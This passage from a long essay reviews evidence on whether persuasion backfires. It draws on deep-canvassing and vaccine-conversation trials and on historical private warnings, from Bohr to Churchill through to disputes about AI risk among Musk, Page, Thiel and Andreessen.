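In the immigration trial, Kalla and Broockman compared the full conversation with a placebo chat and with a shorter version that left out the stories but kept the arguments and corrections. Over the following months, the full conversation moved people's attitudes by an average of 0.08 standard deviations, a small effect that was still present about four and a half months later. People who had the full conversation strongly supported 33 per cent of the pro-immigrant policies on average, against 29 per cent in the placebo group.

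The shorter version moved attitudes by only 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. This may be the more interesting result for an advocate worried about backlash, because people did not, on average, move the other way. Canvassers had turned up unannounced to argue for immigrants' rights in places chosen because the organisers expected hostility, just before an election in which immigration was a major issue. Based on a calculation from the published figures, the shorter conversation is unlikely to have lowered support by more than about 0.02 standard deviations.

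The full conversation lasted 11 minutes on average and the shorter one 5, but the second trial suggests that the extra time did not help by itself. Canvassers in Atlanta, Cleveland, Jacksonville and Scottsdale either exchanged stories with voters and showed them a video of a transgender woman's experience, or only showed and discussed the video. The first version took about three minutes longer, but both moved attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, so voters apparently did not have to tell stories of their own. The trial was too small to rule out a modest difference between the versions.

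The third trial used telephone conversations instead of face-to-face ones. They lasted under seven minutes on average and had about half the effect, 0.04 standard deviations. In the second and third trials, all participants also saw an opposing advertisement during the follow-up surveys, and the changes in attitude persisted.

None of these trials tested the effect of listening separately. *Listen for a change?* (2025) did. In the study, 1,485 Americans each talked by video with a professional canvasser about unauthorised immigration for about ten minutes. The study independently randomised whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an immigrant and whether the canvasser listened attentively and without judging. The story reduced prejudice and changed people's policy views, and the effect lasted five weeks. Good listening made people think better of the canvasser, but the story worked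 just as well without it.

That result surprised the researchers, and it is awkward for anyone who recommends deep canvassing mainly as a way of listening. According to Hebrew University's press release *Does Listening Really Change Minds?*, it suggests that what people say, especially personal stories, may matter more for persuasion than how they say it. Still, being liked afterwards has some value for an advocate who is trying not to make enemies, even if the other person's opinion stays the same.

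Listening may also make people's views less extreme without persuading them to agree with the listener. *Listening to understand* reports four experiments, three of them with live conversations, in which good listening during a disagreement made speakers less defensive and their attitudes less extreme. The two sets of results do not necessarily conflict, because persuasion and moderation are different outcomes. Moderation may be more relevant to whether someone becomes a committed opponent.

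Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, tested which kinds of story help and found support for "perspective-getting", or hearing about the experiences of someone in the group under discussion. It's hard to see an equivalent for a catastrophe that has not happened, since it has no survivors to describe it. An advocate could describe how he became worried, but these trials did not test that kind of story.

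### Whether any group moved the wrong way

The immigration trial would have been a good place to find backlash, because many voters disliked the message and politicians were repeating the opposite message. Kalla and Broockman describe the conversations as broadly persuasive whoever took part, with clear gains among Republicans and independents. None of the groups they discuss moved away from the message. Results for small groups are imprecise, so a weak reversal in one would be easy to miss.

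*Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) used data from eight experiments with 6,139 observations and found that people responded about equally well to canvassers whether or not they shared their race, age or gender. Sharing a race added 0.007 standard deviations (standard error 0.028) to an average canvassing effect of about 0.10. Eighty per cent of the academics and campaigners asked to predict the result had expected a shared race to help. Other similarities, such as working in the same profession, might still make a listener feel less threatened.

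Deep canvassing may help even on subjects where other approaches have not. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025) reports that conversations about race and criminal justice could build support for policies to reduce racial inequality. Earlier research on discussing racism had commonly found no effect or a backlash.

The main weakness of all these trials is who agreed to take part. For the immigration trial, the researchers invited about 217,600 registered voters to an online survey, and 7,870 (3.6 per cent) completed it. Canvassers reached 2,374 of them, of whom 1,578 answered the first follow-up survey. People willing to fill in long surveys for strangers are probably more patient than average, so they are unlikely to include voters who would slam the door and write to a newspaper about the visit. The Wisconsin experiment did not recruit its voters in advance, so it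 had a better chance of detecting such reactions.

Canvassing also affects the canvassers. In *Voter Outreach Campaigns Can Reduce Affective Polarization among Implementing Political Activists*, Kalla and Broockman studied activists in three campaigns who tried to persuade people with opposing views. They argue that such work can make activists less hostile to the other side by letting them hear how opponents see things. Less hostile advocates might be less likely to provoke the next listener, but that would need to be tested separately.

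### Climate conversations on the doorstep

The evidence on climate is much thinner. Future of Good's *Deep canvassing* describes how the group Neighbours United used the method in a smelting town in rural British Columbia, where many people presumably depended on heavy industry. It reports that the campaign influenced 40 per cent of the residents surveyed and helped to pass clean energy legislation. That figure is remarkably high compared with the trials on prejudice, but it needs to be checked against similar residents who had no conversation, because people who have just spent time with a friendly canvasser may say they changed their minds out of politeness.

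A randomised study would be more convincing, but it would have to be fairly large. In *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026), research assistants read a script about the scientific consensus to American residents in brief doorstep conversations. As the title indicates, beliefs moved in the intended direction. The study had 158 participants. If they were split evenly between two groups, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, which is several times the average effect of deep canvassing. A study of that size would also provide almost no evidence about a minority who reacted badly.

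### Vaccine conversations with new parents

Doctors and nurses have to talk to parents who are sceptical of vaccines every day, and their success is easy to measure by whether the child gets vaccinated.

One approach is motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for change. The Canadian paediatrician Arnaud Gagneur and his colleagues used a version of it in Quebec maternity wards. A counsellor asked a mother what she already knew and thought about vaccines, then asked permission before offering information. The counsellor fitted the information to her concerns, asked what she made of it, and left the decision to her.

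In the team's first study, published in 2018, vaccine coverage was 3.2 percentage points higher at three months of age among babies whose mothers had had such a session, and 7.3 points higher at seven months. The study was not randomised, so other differences between the two groups of families may explain part of the gap. In a later study at several hospitals, the share of mothers who intended to vaccinate rose from 78 per cent before the session to 90 per cent after it. That study had no control group for this comparison, and some mothers may have answered to please a kind counsellor who had just spent twenty minutes with them. The coverage figures are stronger evidence because they don't depend on what mothers said.

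These results fit the idea that respecting a person's freedom reduces resistance, but research on ordinary check-ups fits it less well. In 2013 the American paediatrician Douglas Opel and his colleagues published an analysis of 111 filmed conversations about vaccines. Some doctors opened by presuming the child would be vaccinated ("Well, we have to do some shots"). Others asked an open question ("What do you want to do about shots?"). Parents were much more likely to object after the question. When doctors persisted with their original recommendation, 47 per cent of the parents who had initially objected accepted it.

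In 2015 the researchers published a second analysis of the same visits. Parents whose doctor had asked about vaccination, rather than presumed it, were far less likely to have accepted all the vaccines by the end of the visit. They were also more likely to rate the visit highly, with odds about 17 times as high, although the confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 200. The presumptive opening seems to have got more children vaccinated but left parents less happy with the visit.

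This was an observational study, and doctors may have chosen the gentler opening for mothers they knew distrusted vaccines, which would make asking look less effective than it is. But a 2017 randomised trial by Noel Brewer and colleagues had a similar result. It assigned 30 clinics in North Carolina to have their staff trained to announce that a child was due for the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine, trained to hold open-ended conversations about it, or given no training. Six months later, the share of 11- and 12-year-olds who had started the vaccine had risen by 5.4 percentage points more in the clinics trained to make announcements than in those with no training. The clinics trained to hold conversations did no better than those with no training.

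Always stressing that someone is free to choose can be a mistake, at least for a doctor. An open question may suggest that vaccination is controversial, or that the doctor has no firm view. Most parents are willing to go along with a routine, and an opening that presumes they will vaccinate lets them do so without making a decision. This may work less by persuading parents than by making acceptance the easiest choice.

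A dinner guest has no such routine to rely on, so "Well, you'll be wanting to support a treaty" would sound strange. The doctor also needs agreement only for the next few minutes, while a risk advocate usually wants someone to hold a view for years and perhaps act on it, so annoying the listener could do the advocate more harm.

Clinic staff can combine the two approaches by starting with a presumptive opening and switching to motivational interviewing if the parent objects. In a randomised trial published in 2018, Amanda Dempsey and colleagues tested a package that taught staff both. More adolescents started the HPV vaccine in the clinics that received the package than in the others. The package also included fact sheets and other materials, so the trial can't show how much the conversations contributed.

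### Children who influenced their parents

Most canvassers are strangers to the people they talk to, but a North Carolina trial published by Danielle Lawson and colleagues in 2019 tested the influence of children on their own parents. Some middle-school pupils took a course on climate change that included interviewing a parent, while others had their usual lessons. Parents of the pupils who took the course ended up more concerned about climate change than the other parents.

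The effect was largest among fathers and among politically conservative parents, and daughters seemed to be more persuasive than sons. Hart and Nisbet found a boomerang effect among conservatives in response to a news story, but the conservative parents in this trial became more concerned. They had started with the least concern, however, so they had the most room to move.

Lawson and colleagues suggest that children are less influenced by the politics of the subject. Parents also have good reason to trust that a twelve-year-old doing her homework isn't manipulating them. The child asked questions instead of arguing, much as deep canvassers do. The trial did not separate these three explanations, and an adult advocate could copy only the questions.

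### How people judge an attempt to persuade them

These experiments all measured what people thought or did after someone approached them. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) instead studied how people judge an approach before it happens. They surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. Each person named a political or social issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that took a different position on it and wanted to talk with them about it.

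Half of them read that theTalk's purpose was to inform, and half read that it was openly to persuade. They also read that they would talk to either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot. No conversation took place. People spent an average of about 20 seconds on the page with the description and then rated the idea.

Nearly every rating showed a persuasion penalty. The table gives how much difference the persuasive purpose made, in points on seven-point scales, with the same difference in standard deviations in brackets.

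| Rating | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to one's freedom | +0.87 (0.51) | +0.79 (0.50) |
| Acceptability | −0.50 (0.33) | −0.57 (0.41) |
| Positive impact | −0.30 (0.19) | −0.31 (0.22) |
| Intention to avoid campaigns in future | +0.42 (0.25) | +0.56 (0.35) |
| Negative view of the sponsor | +0.38 (0.28) | +0.40 (0.32) |
| Willingness to take part | −0.18 (0.09) | −0.23 (0.12) |

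All the differences were larger than chance would easily produce, except the American one for willingness to take part. The biggest difference was in felt threat, but the openly persuasive approach still scored only about 4 out of 7 in both countries, the midpoint of the scale. On average, people did not regard it as a serious attack on their freedom.

The penalty for the sponsor is the finding most relevant to backlash. People rated an organisation about 0.3 standard deviations lower when it said it wanted to change their minds, before they had heard any of its arguments. This drop is larger than the gain in attitudes from a typical deep-canvassing conversation. But the two figures measure different things, and an impression formed in 20 seconds may not last the day.

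Chatbots also did worse than human campaigners on five of the six ratings. But in the UK, stating a persuasive purpose cut people's willingness to talk to a human by about 0.43 points, compared with about 0.03 for a chatbot, based on the published figures. In the US, the corresponding difference between humans and chatbots was too small to distinguish from chance.

The study compared two kinds of approach, both from a campaign that disagreed with the person. Every participant was told about a campaign, so the study can't show whether an informational approach also damages the sponsor. It doesn't show that people who dislike the idea of being persuaded would refuse to talk when someone actually turned up. In Kalla and Broockman's immigration trial, about 70 per cent of the voters who came to the door and were assigned to the full conversation stayed to the end.

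## Cases in which a private warning went wrong

Canvassers rarely get to argue with a prime minister, and few experiments follow anyone for more than a few months. Historians and journalists have described private warnings to very powerful people, and what those people did for years afterwards. But a case history has no comparison group, so it can't show what the listener would have done without the conversation. The best substitute is to ask the same four questions about every case:

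1. What did the listener think beforehand?
2. What did the listener say the conversation had done?
3. What other motives did the listener have?
4. What did the listener do afterwards?

If the first and third answers already account for the fourth, the conversation probably made little difference.

### Bohr and Churchill

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr was advising the secret American and British project to build an atomic bomb. He feared a nuclear arms race after the war and wanted the two governments to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and seek international control of it. President Franklin Roosevelt heard about this from his friend Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice. According to johnw's blog essay *The Thinkability of Nuclear Weapons*, Roosevelt said he was "worried sick" about the problem and suggested that Bohr talk to Winston Churchill.

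According to the same essay, Churchill kept Bohr waiting for five weeks and then, on 16 May, gave him half of the promised hour. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports that Churchill angrily rejected Bohr's idea. Six days later, in *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (Bohr, 1944), Bohr wrote that he feared he had given the wrong impression of his talks in Washington. He said that he had not meant to comment on the two leaders' arrangements and that responsibility lay "with the statesmen alone". That wording is probably what reactance researchers would recommend, but it had no visible effect.

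In September the two leaders met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. In a short secret note, *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire*, Roosevelt and Churchill (1944) refused to tell the world about the bomb with a view to international control. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities and steps to ensure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". The next day Churchill wrote to his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, that Bohr ought to be locked up, or at least made to see that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". He added that he had disliked Bohr, with his hair all over his head, when they met. The historian Margaret Gowing published this message in 1964.

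Churchill clearly came to dislike Bohr, but he had settled his policy before they met. The International Churchill Society (2013) describes an agreement of August 1943 in which Churchill and Roosevelt promised not to give third parties any information about the bomb without each other's consent. Churchill had badly needed that agreement because, as the historian Farmelo notes, the Americans had been trying to end nuclear collaboration with Britain. Telling Moscow would have put the partnership at risk. In his message to Cherwell, Churchill also gave reasons for anger that had nothing to do with Bohr's manner. Bohr had discussed the bomb with Frankfurter without permission and was in touch with a Soviet physicist.

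Roosevelt's conduct is another reason to doubt that Bohr's bad meeting with Churchill mattered much. Byers reports that Roosevelt listened to Bohr sympathetically, but he then signed the same note as Churchill. An advocate judging by the mood of the two meetings would have counted only the one with Roosevelt as a success.

The enquiries had little effect, and Bohr went on advising the bomb project. Days after the Hyde Park meeting, Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, wrote in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (Atomic Archive, 1944) that he and General Leslie Groves, the project's head, saw little danger that Bohr would be indiscreet.

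Without Bohr, the two leaders might never have put their refusal in writing. But the note was secret, so hardly anyone could hold them to it. Churchill sent Stimson a photograph of the note in 1945 because Roosevelt had died and the responsible American officials had no authenticated text (*Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*). Churchill later moved some way towards Bohr's position. By the time he retired in 1955, he was a committed advocate of détente with the Soviet Union, according to the Churchill Archive's *Churchill and Nuclear Weapons*.

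### Szilard and Byrnes

A year after Bohr's visit to London, the Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard tried to give the American government a similar warning, that using the bomb against Japan might start an arms race with the Soviet Union. Roosevelt died before Szilard could get a memorandum to him, and Szilard knew nobody who knew the new president, Harry Truman. He reasoned that a project as large as the Manhattan Project must employ someone from Kansas City, near Truman's home town, and three days later he had an appointment at the White House. Truman's staff sent him on to James Byrnes, a private citizen in South Carolina who would soon become secretary of state.

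According to Szilard's *Reminiscences*, taped years after the meeting, Byrnes said Groves had told him there was no uranium in Russia. Byrnes asked how Congress would ever pay for atomic research if it saw no result from the two billion dollars already spent. He thought the bomb might make Russia more manageable, and added that Szilard, as a Hungarian, would surely not want Russian troops to stay in Hungary. Szilard was "completely flabbergasted", and recalled that he had rarely been so depressed as on the walk back to the station.

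In his 1958 memoir, *All in One Lifetime*, Byrnes wrote that Szilard had wanted scientists to discuss policy with the cabinet, and that Szilard's demeanour and wish to take part in policymaking had made an unfavourable impression on him. Unusually, both men agreed that the conversation damaged Byrnes's opinion of Szilard.

On 1 June, within days of Szilard's visit, Byrnes recommended to the government's secret advisory committee on the bomb that the United States use it against Japan as soon as possible. Despite the timing, there is no sign that the meeting made Byrnes more in favour of using the bomb. He had argued for its political value during the meeting itself, and he also had a practical politician's worry about Congress. Byers cites minutes from May 1943 in which officials already discussed a Japanese target.

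Groves comes closer to being a committed opponent. He summoned one of Szilard's companions and complained that Szilard had gravely breached security by handing Byrnes a secret document. In July, Szilard circulated a petition against using the bomb on Japanese cities, and Groves held it back until August, so it never reached Truman. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Groves then looked for evidence of wrongdoing he could use to punish Szilard, and wrote to Churchill's scientific adviser for help. But the museum also says that Groves had long disliked Szilard, so the visit to Byrnes gave him a new grievance against a man he already disliked.

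The visit also had a useful, unplanned result. To calm the uproar, the physicist Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago laboratory where Szilard worked, set up a committee to consider whether and how to use the bomb. Its June report, known as the Franck Report, urged demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited area. The government did not follow this advice, but the scientists had put their case through an official channel.

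### Oppenheimer and Truman

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, met Truman on 25 October 1945. In the popular version of the meeting, Oppenheimer says he has blood on his hands, Truman offers him a handkerchief, and after Oppenheimer leaves, Truman shouts that he never wants to see him again.

Contingent Magazine's *Blood on Our Hands* (2023) traces each part of the story to its source. The earliest source is a memo Truman wrote about six months after the meeting, in which he called Oppenheimer a "cry baby" scientist who had spent most of it wringing his hands and saying there was blood on them. In December 1946 Truman told the story to the new Atomic Energy Commission, and one of its members, David Lilienthal, wrote it in his diary that night. In that version, Truman replied that the blood was on his own hands and that Oppenheimer should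 let him worry about it.

The angrier lines came later. Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, said in 1969 that he had accompanied Oppenheimer and that Truman had told him afterwards never to bring "that damn fool" back. Truman's appointment calendar shows that Acheson was not there. An even ruder version, popular online, comes from a French translation of Acheson's words translated back into English. The handkerchief appears in neither of the 1946 sources, and the magazine doubts that Truman ever produced it.

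Truman may have spoken fairly kindly to Oppenheimer in the meeting. The magazine suggests that he became angry only afterwards, and that each retelling placed more of the anger in the meeting itself. He wrote the "cry baby" memo just after Oppenheimer had sent him a letter criticising a planned bomb test, so the memo may reflect his irritation at that letter as much as his reaction to the conversation.

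Before the meeting, Truman saw the bomb mainly as a matter of national security. When Oppenheimer said he did not know when the Soviet Union would have one, Truman answered, "Never." The magazine guesses that Truman may also have resented a scientist claiming responsibility for a decision he regarded as his own.

Truman's policy did not turn against Oppenheimer's cause. Three weeks after the meeting, Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada proposed a United Nations commission to work toward international control of atomic energy. In early 1946 Oppenheimer helped write the American plan for it, and that December Truman appointed him to the committee that advised the Atomic Energy Commission. The plan failed, mostly because the American and Soviet governments did not trust each other. The meeting seems to have lowered Truman's respect for Oppenheimer, but Truman still gave him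 influential work.

### A warning that Roosevelt accepted

The best-known private warning that succeeded also came from Szilard. In the summer of 1939 he feared that Germany might build an atomic bomb. His friends' first approaches to the American government had gone badly. After the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi explained uranium to a navy committee, one of the navy's advisers telephoned a colleague to ask whether Fermi was a Fascist.

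Szilard then met Alexander Sachs, an economist who had worked for Roosevelt's New Deal. Sachs told him not to bother with government departments and offered to personally deliver a letter to the president if Albert Einstein would write one. Einstein signed a letter dated 2 August. For two months nothing happened, and Szilard and his friends were about to look for another messenger when Sachs telephoned in October. He had seen the president, and the president had appointed a committee.

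Roosevelt's case looks very different from Churchill's on the four questions. Roosevelt had no known policy on nuclear fission for the warning to contradict. War had just broken out in Europe, so he had a strong reason to care about a possible German weapon. He also knew the person who brought the message, and the request was small. The conversation is famous because Sachs described it well, with a story about Napoleon turning down the inventor of the steamship, so its best lines need the same caution as Truman's.

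Even this success produced little for a long time. At the committee's first meeting, an army officer lectured the scientists that morale, not weapons, wins wars. The physicist Eugene Wigner, whom Szilard calls the most polite of them, replied that if so, perhaps the army's budget should be cut. The officer then agreed to give them $2,000. This exchange is slight evidence against the view that advocates must never embarrass anyone. The committee eventually promised $6,000, and the money arrived in the spring of 1940. According to Szilard, nobody in the United States ran an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and that spring. In June 1940 the chairman dissolved a technical subcommittee that included Szilard and Fermi, partly because they were not American citizens.

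Historians might now describe the approach to Roosevelt as a polite failure if the project had not later become a high priority. That happened only after British scientists argued that a bomb was practical.

### Three physicists and climate policy

In *Experiences of Modernity in the Greenhouse* (2008), the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen studied three listeners who became committed opponents, asking why these eminent American physicists had lent their authority to the campaign against climate policy. Robert Jastrow had founded a NASA research institute, William Nierenberg had directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, and Frederick Seitz had been president of the National Academy of Sciences. In 1989 the think tank they had founded, the George C. Marshall Institute, published a report that played down global warming, and they presented its arguments to the White House.

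Lahsen explains the three men's choice largely by status and their idea of what science is for. They had built their careers when physicists enjoyed great prestige and easy access to government. Later, many Americans began to distrust nuclear technology, environmental movements grew, and other sciences gained influence. The three men saw alarm about the climate as part of a wider turn against the kind of progress they had spent their lives working toward.

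Personal slights may have contributed. The three had set up the institute in 1984 to defend President Reagan's plan for missile defences in space, which thousands of fellow scientists publicly refused to work on. That refusal very likely hurt them, and it may have made them more willing to believe that scientific majorities were politically motivated.

But prior politics probably explains more. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) that the physicists' anti-communism led them to see environmental regulation as a threat to economic freedom. The physicists' institute was already five years old when it published its report on warming. Nierenberg had chaired a National Academy report on carbon dioxide in 1983 that advised caution rather than panic, so his relaxed view predated the public alarm of the late 1980s. Loss of status can't be the whole explanation,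 because most physicists of that generation went through the same changes without joining any campaign, but it may explain why these conservatives, out of many, chose to fight about science.

No climate scientist is known to have turned Jastrow into an opponent through a private conversation. If personal contact mattered, it was probably his decades of working with people who shared his views.

### Musk and Page

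Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, has warned people privately about AI for more than a decade. He testified in court in April 2026 that he had spoken to "anyone and everyone" about it, and recalled his brother calling the subject a "buzzkill", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). He frequently raised it with Google co-founder Larry Page, a close friend at whose house he often stayed.

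Musk's biographer, Isaacson (2023), writes in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* that Musk raised the danger almost obsessively in late-night talks with Page, who was dismissive. At one of Musk's birthday parties in Napa Valley, they argued in front of other guests. Musk said AI might make humans extinct. Page replied that machines surpassing humans would simply be the next stage of evolution, and he accused Musk of being a "specieist", someone biased in favour of his own species.

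The quarrel certainly happened. The sources for *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) included two of the party guests, and the physicist Max Tegmark, who witnessed the quarrel, described it in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. Isaacson dates the party to 2013, but Metz and colleagues date it to July 2015.

They also disagree on why the friendship ended. Metz and colleagues report that the two men stopped speaking soon after the party. Musk usually gives a different reason. He told Isaacson that Page "felt betrayed" when Musk hired Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's best AI researchers, for a new rival laboratory (Fortune, 2023). He repeated this under oath in 2026, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. Losing a top researcher to a friend would anger most executives, whatever they thought about extinction.

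Page has said very little about the quarrel in public, so the second of the four questions has no good answer. His view of AI seems not to have changed, and he kept running a company that expected to profit from it. There is no record of him campaigning against AI safety. By Isaacson's account, Page agreed to create a safety council for DeepMind, an AI company Google had bought, with Musk as a member. The council met once. Years of warnings from a close friend failed to persuade him, but they don't appear to have made him a committed opponent.

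### Warned listeners who founded competitors

Musk says the quarrel had a greater effect on him. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" he told the court (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Musk co-founded OpenAI with the investor Sam Altman in late 2015 as a counterweight to Google.

The dates make his explanation doubtful. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show Altman already suggesting in June 2015 how often Musk might visit the planned laboratory's researchers. If Metz and colleagues are right about the date of the party, the planning began before the insult. If Isaacson is right, Musk waited two years, and in that time he tried and failed to stop Google from buying DeepMind, which he had invested in. OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that safety had not been a priority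 for Musk and that he cared about being on top, according to Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it’s not OK to ‘loot a charity’* (2026).

Musk himself had been warned in 2012, when DeepMind's co-founder, Demis Hassabis, visited his rocket factory. Musk explained that a colony on Mars would preserve human consciousness if civilisation on Earth collapsed, and Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats. Isaacson writes that Musk was silent for almost a minute. He decided that Hassabis might be right, and invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor it.

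This conversation succeeded by every measure in the persuasion experiments. Musk became more worried and was willing to spend money on his concern. But three years later he started a competitor to DeepMind. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, quotes Mallaby on how angry this made Hassabis. Musk and another guest had attended a DeepMind safety meeting and then, in Hassabis's view, used what they heard there to double-cross him.

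The pattern repeated itself in 2021, when Dario Amodei and other OpenAI researchers, who thought the company had become too commercial, left and founded Anthropic. Musk, who had left OpenAI in 2018, started another AI company, xAI, in 2023. In July 2026 he said that his attempt to counter Google had ended up speeding up the race (*Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI*, The News International, 2026). Szilard's 1939 warning had a similar outcome, as the US government, which he had warned about a possible German atomic bomb, built its own.

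These listeners agreed with the advocate about the danger, so the result was not a boomerang effect. They concluded that someone would build the technology and that it would be safer if they built it than if someone else did. An advocate who warns that "whoever builds this first will control the future" practically invites an ambitious listener to draw that conclusion.

The warnings plausibly changed who was in the AI race and made it somewhat faster, though the race might have happened without them. Large companies already saw that AI might be valuable. In late 2012, Google, Microsoft, the Chinese company Baidu and DeepMind all bid for the services of the Canadian researcher Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, and the price reached $44 million, according to Metz and colleagues. Still, OpenAI recruited partly by promising to be safer than Google, and without that promise Sutskever, for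 one, might have stayed at Google.

### Thiel's change of side

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates on the dangers of advanced AI, helped one of the leading AI companies get started. He had co-founded the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that worked on those dangers, and he introduced one of its early donors, the investor and PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, to Hassabis. In 2010 Thiel and his venture capital firm agreed to put £1.4 million into DeepMind and became its first major investor.

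Thiel is now among the harshest critics of people who warn about AI. In a 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, he argued that a future tyrant could take over the world by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising safety. *The Washington Post* reported that in private lectures that autumn, he named Yudkowsky as an example of the sort of person who might be the Antichrist.

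By his own account, his views stayed much the same while the advocates' views changed. He has said that the people he funded began as enthusiasts for technology and turned into something like Luddites. His account has some support in his 2011 essay, "The End of the Future", which argued that technological progress had slowed dangerously. Someone who thinks so can happily pay for research on making AI safe, but will be alarmed when the same researchers call for governments to stop AI development.

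A less generous explanation is that regulation could hurt Palantir, which Thiel co-founded and which sells AI systems to governments, along with many other technology companies he invests in. Both explanations could be true, and neither depends on an unpleasant conversation having taken place. No account of his change mentions one. Thiel knew the advocates for years and heard their arguments at length, but he still became an opponent once their demands changed.

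### Andreessen and the White House

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen says that meetings about AI with Biden administration officials led him and his business partner to support Donald Trump. In December 2024 he told the journalist Bari Weiss that the meetings, held earlier that year, had been alarming. He said the officials had told them not to bother funding AI start-ups, because the government would allow only a few large companies, under its close control. He also said the officials had talked about classifying the mathematics behind AI, as the government had once classified parts of physics.

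The administration's published policy differed from Andreessen's account. In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden directed agencies to promote competition and help small developers. In July 2024, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency advised against immediate restrictions on AI models whose weights anyone can download. Andreessen's account could still be accurate, since an official can say things in a meeting that no department would publish. Without minutes or a recording, outsiders can't tell whether he heard a threat, a prediction or a clumsy remark about how expensive AI was becoming.

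Whatever the officials said, Andreessen had already publicly committed himself against warnings about AI. In June 2023 he had published an essay comparing the movement that warns about AI to a cult, and that October he published a manifesto that listed "existential risk" among the ideas of the enemy. The meetings therefore revealed his opposition rather than causing it.

He also had other reasons to support Trump. His firm invested heavily in cryptocurrency, which the Biden administration was regulating strictly. In July 2024 he described a proposed tax on unrealised investment gains as the final straw. He did not emphasise the meetings with officials as a reason until several months later.

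They may still have made him willing to do more. His firm later helped fund an industry campaign group that opposes strict AI laws. This case fits reactance theory better than the others do, because officials with the power to restrict his business appeared to be telling him that they would. But like a vaccine mandate, it involved power more than persuasion.

### Why the failures are memorable

There is good evidence that private warnings to Churchill, Byrnes, Truman and Page went badly. Each man kept roughly the view he had started with, and the main damage was to his opinion of the advocate. Thiel and the three physicists did become committed opponents, but nobody has identified a conversation that caused it. Andreessen is the only committed opponent for whom there is good evidence of private meetings that went badly, and he had taken his public stand a year before them.

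This is only mild evidence that a single private warning rarely creates a powerful opponent, because there are few cases and the listeners were unusual. Most of them already had a policy, a company or a reputation to protect, so an ordinary acquaintance might react differently.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem. If advocates gave 10,000 private warnings and 100 ended badly, the failure rate would be 1 per cent. But if writers described only seven of the failures, every warning their readers learned about would be a failure. The seven stories would read the same if the true rate were 50 per cent.

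Writers also prefer failures that include a memorable line. Musk warned President Obama about AI at a private meeting in May 2015. "Obama got it," he told Isaacson, but he realised that the president was not going to do anything. Obama's inaction may well have mattered more than Page calling Musk a "speciesist", yet the quarrel with Page is far more famous because it took place by a fire pit at a party and included an unfamiliar word. The same preference probably explains how the handkerchief entered the story of Truman's meeting with Oppenheimer.

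Failures can also be missing from the record, because a listener who quietly decides to obstruct an advocate has no reason to say so. Szilard did not see Groves keeping his petition from Truman. Historians learned of this from the army's papers, and few companies or private citizens leave similar records.

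## How organised opposition to risk movements forms

The last step from irritation to opposition is to join with others and campaign against the advocate's cause. Sociologists call the result a countermovement. *Environmental Countermovements* (Brulle and Aronczyk, 2019) uses David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg's definition of a countermovement as a network of people and organisations that cares about the same issues as a movement, but makes competing demands on the government and competes for public attention. Meyer and Staggenborg's 1996 article is also the best-known account of why countermovements appear, and it does not include badly handled conversations among the causes.

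### Success, threat and allies

Simin Fadaee's chapter in *Women's Movements and Countermovements* (Derichs and Fennert, 2014) summarises Meyer and Staggenborg's three conditions for organised opposition to form: the movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten some group's interests, and political allies are available to help the opponents organise. The opposition is more likely to last if its leaders can present the dispute as part of a larger conflict over values.

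If a movement's success provokes opposition, opponents should organise soon after a law, vote or court ruling in its favour, and mostly ignore a movement that is making little progress. If threat provokes opposition, the people who stand to lose money, power or a way of life should organise first. If opposition depends on allies, it should grow fastest where officials, parties or churches already sympathise with it.

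American abortion politics follows this pattern fairly closely. According to Staggenborg's *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict*, the Supreme Court's 1973 decision to legalise abortion energised opponents, who could draw on the organisation of the Catholic Church. When the Court overturned that decision in 2022, it energised supporters of abortion rights. After a mixed ruling in 1992, both sides claimed to have lost, because a threat brings in supporters.

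If bad conversations were the main source of organised opposition, we should expect something different:

| | If success, threat and allies explain it | If bad conversations explain it |
|---|---|---|
| When groups form | Soon after the movement starts winning | Gradually, as advocates approach more people |
| Who joins first | People and companies with something to lose | People whom advocates have approached, including many with nothing to lose |
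| Where groups form | Where policies are strict or allies hold office | Where advocates are most numerous |
| What members complain about | The policy | The advocates' manner |

The two explanations can't be distinguished by timing alone, because a movement that is winning also holds more conversations. The theory is also hard to refute from case histories, since almost any movement large enough for historians to notice has had some success.

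### The nuclear freeze

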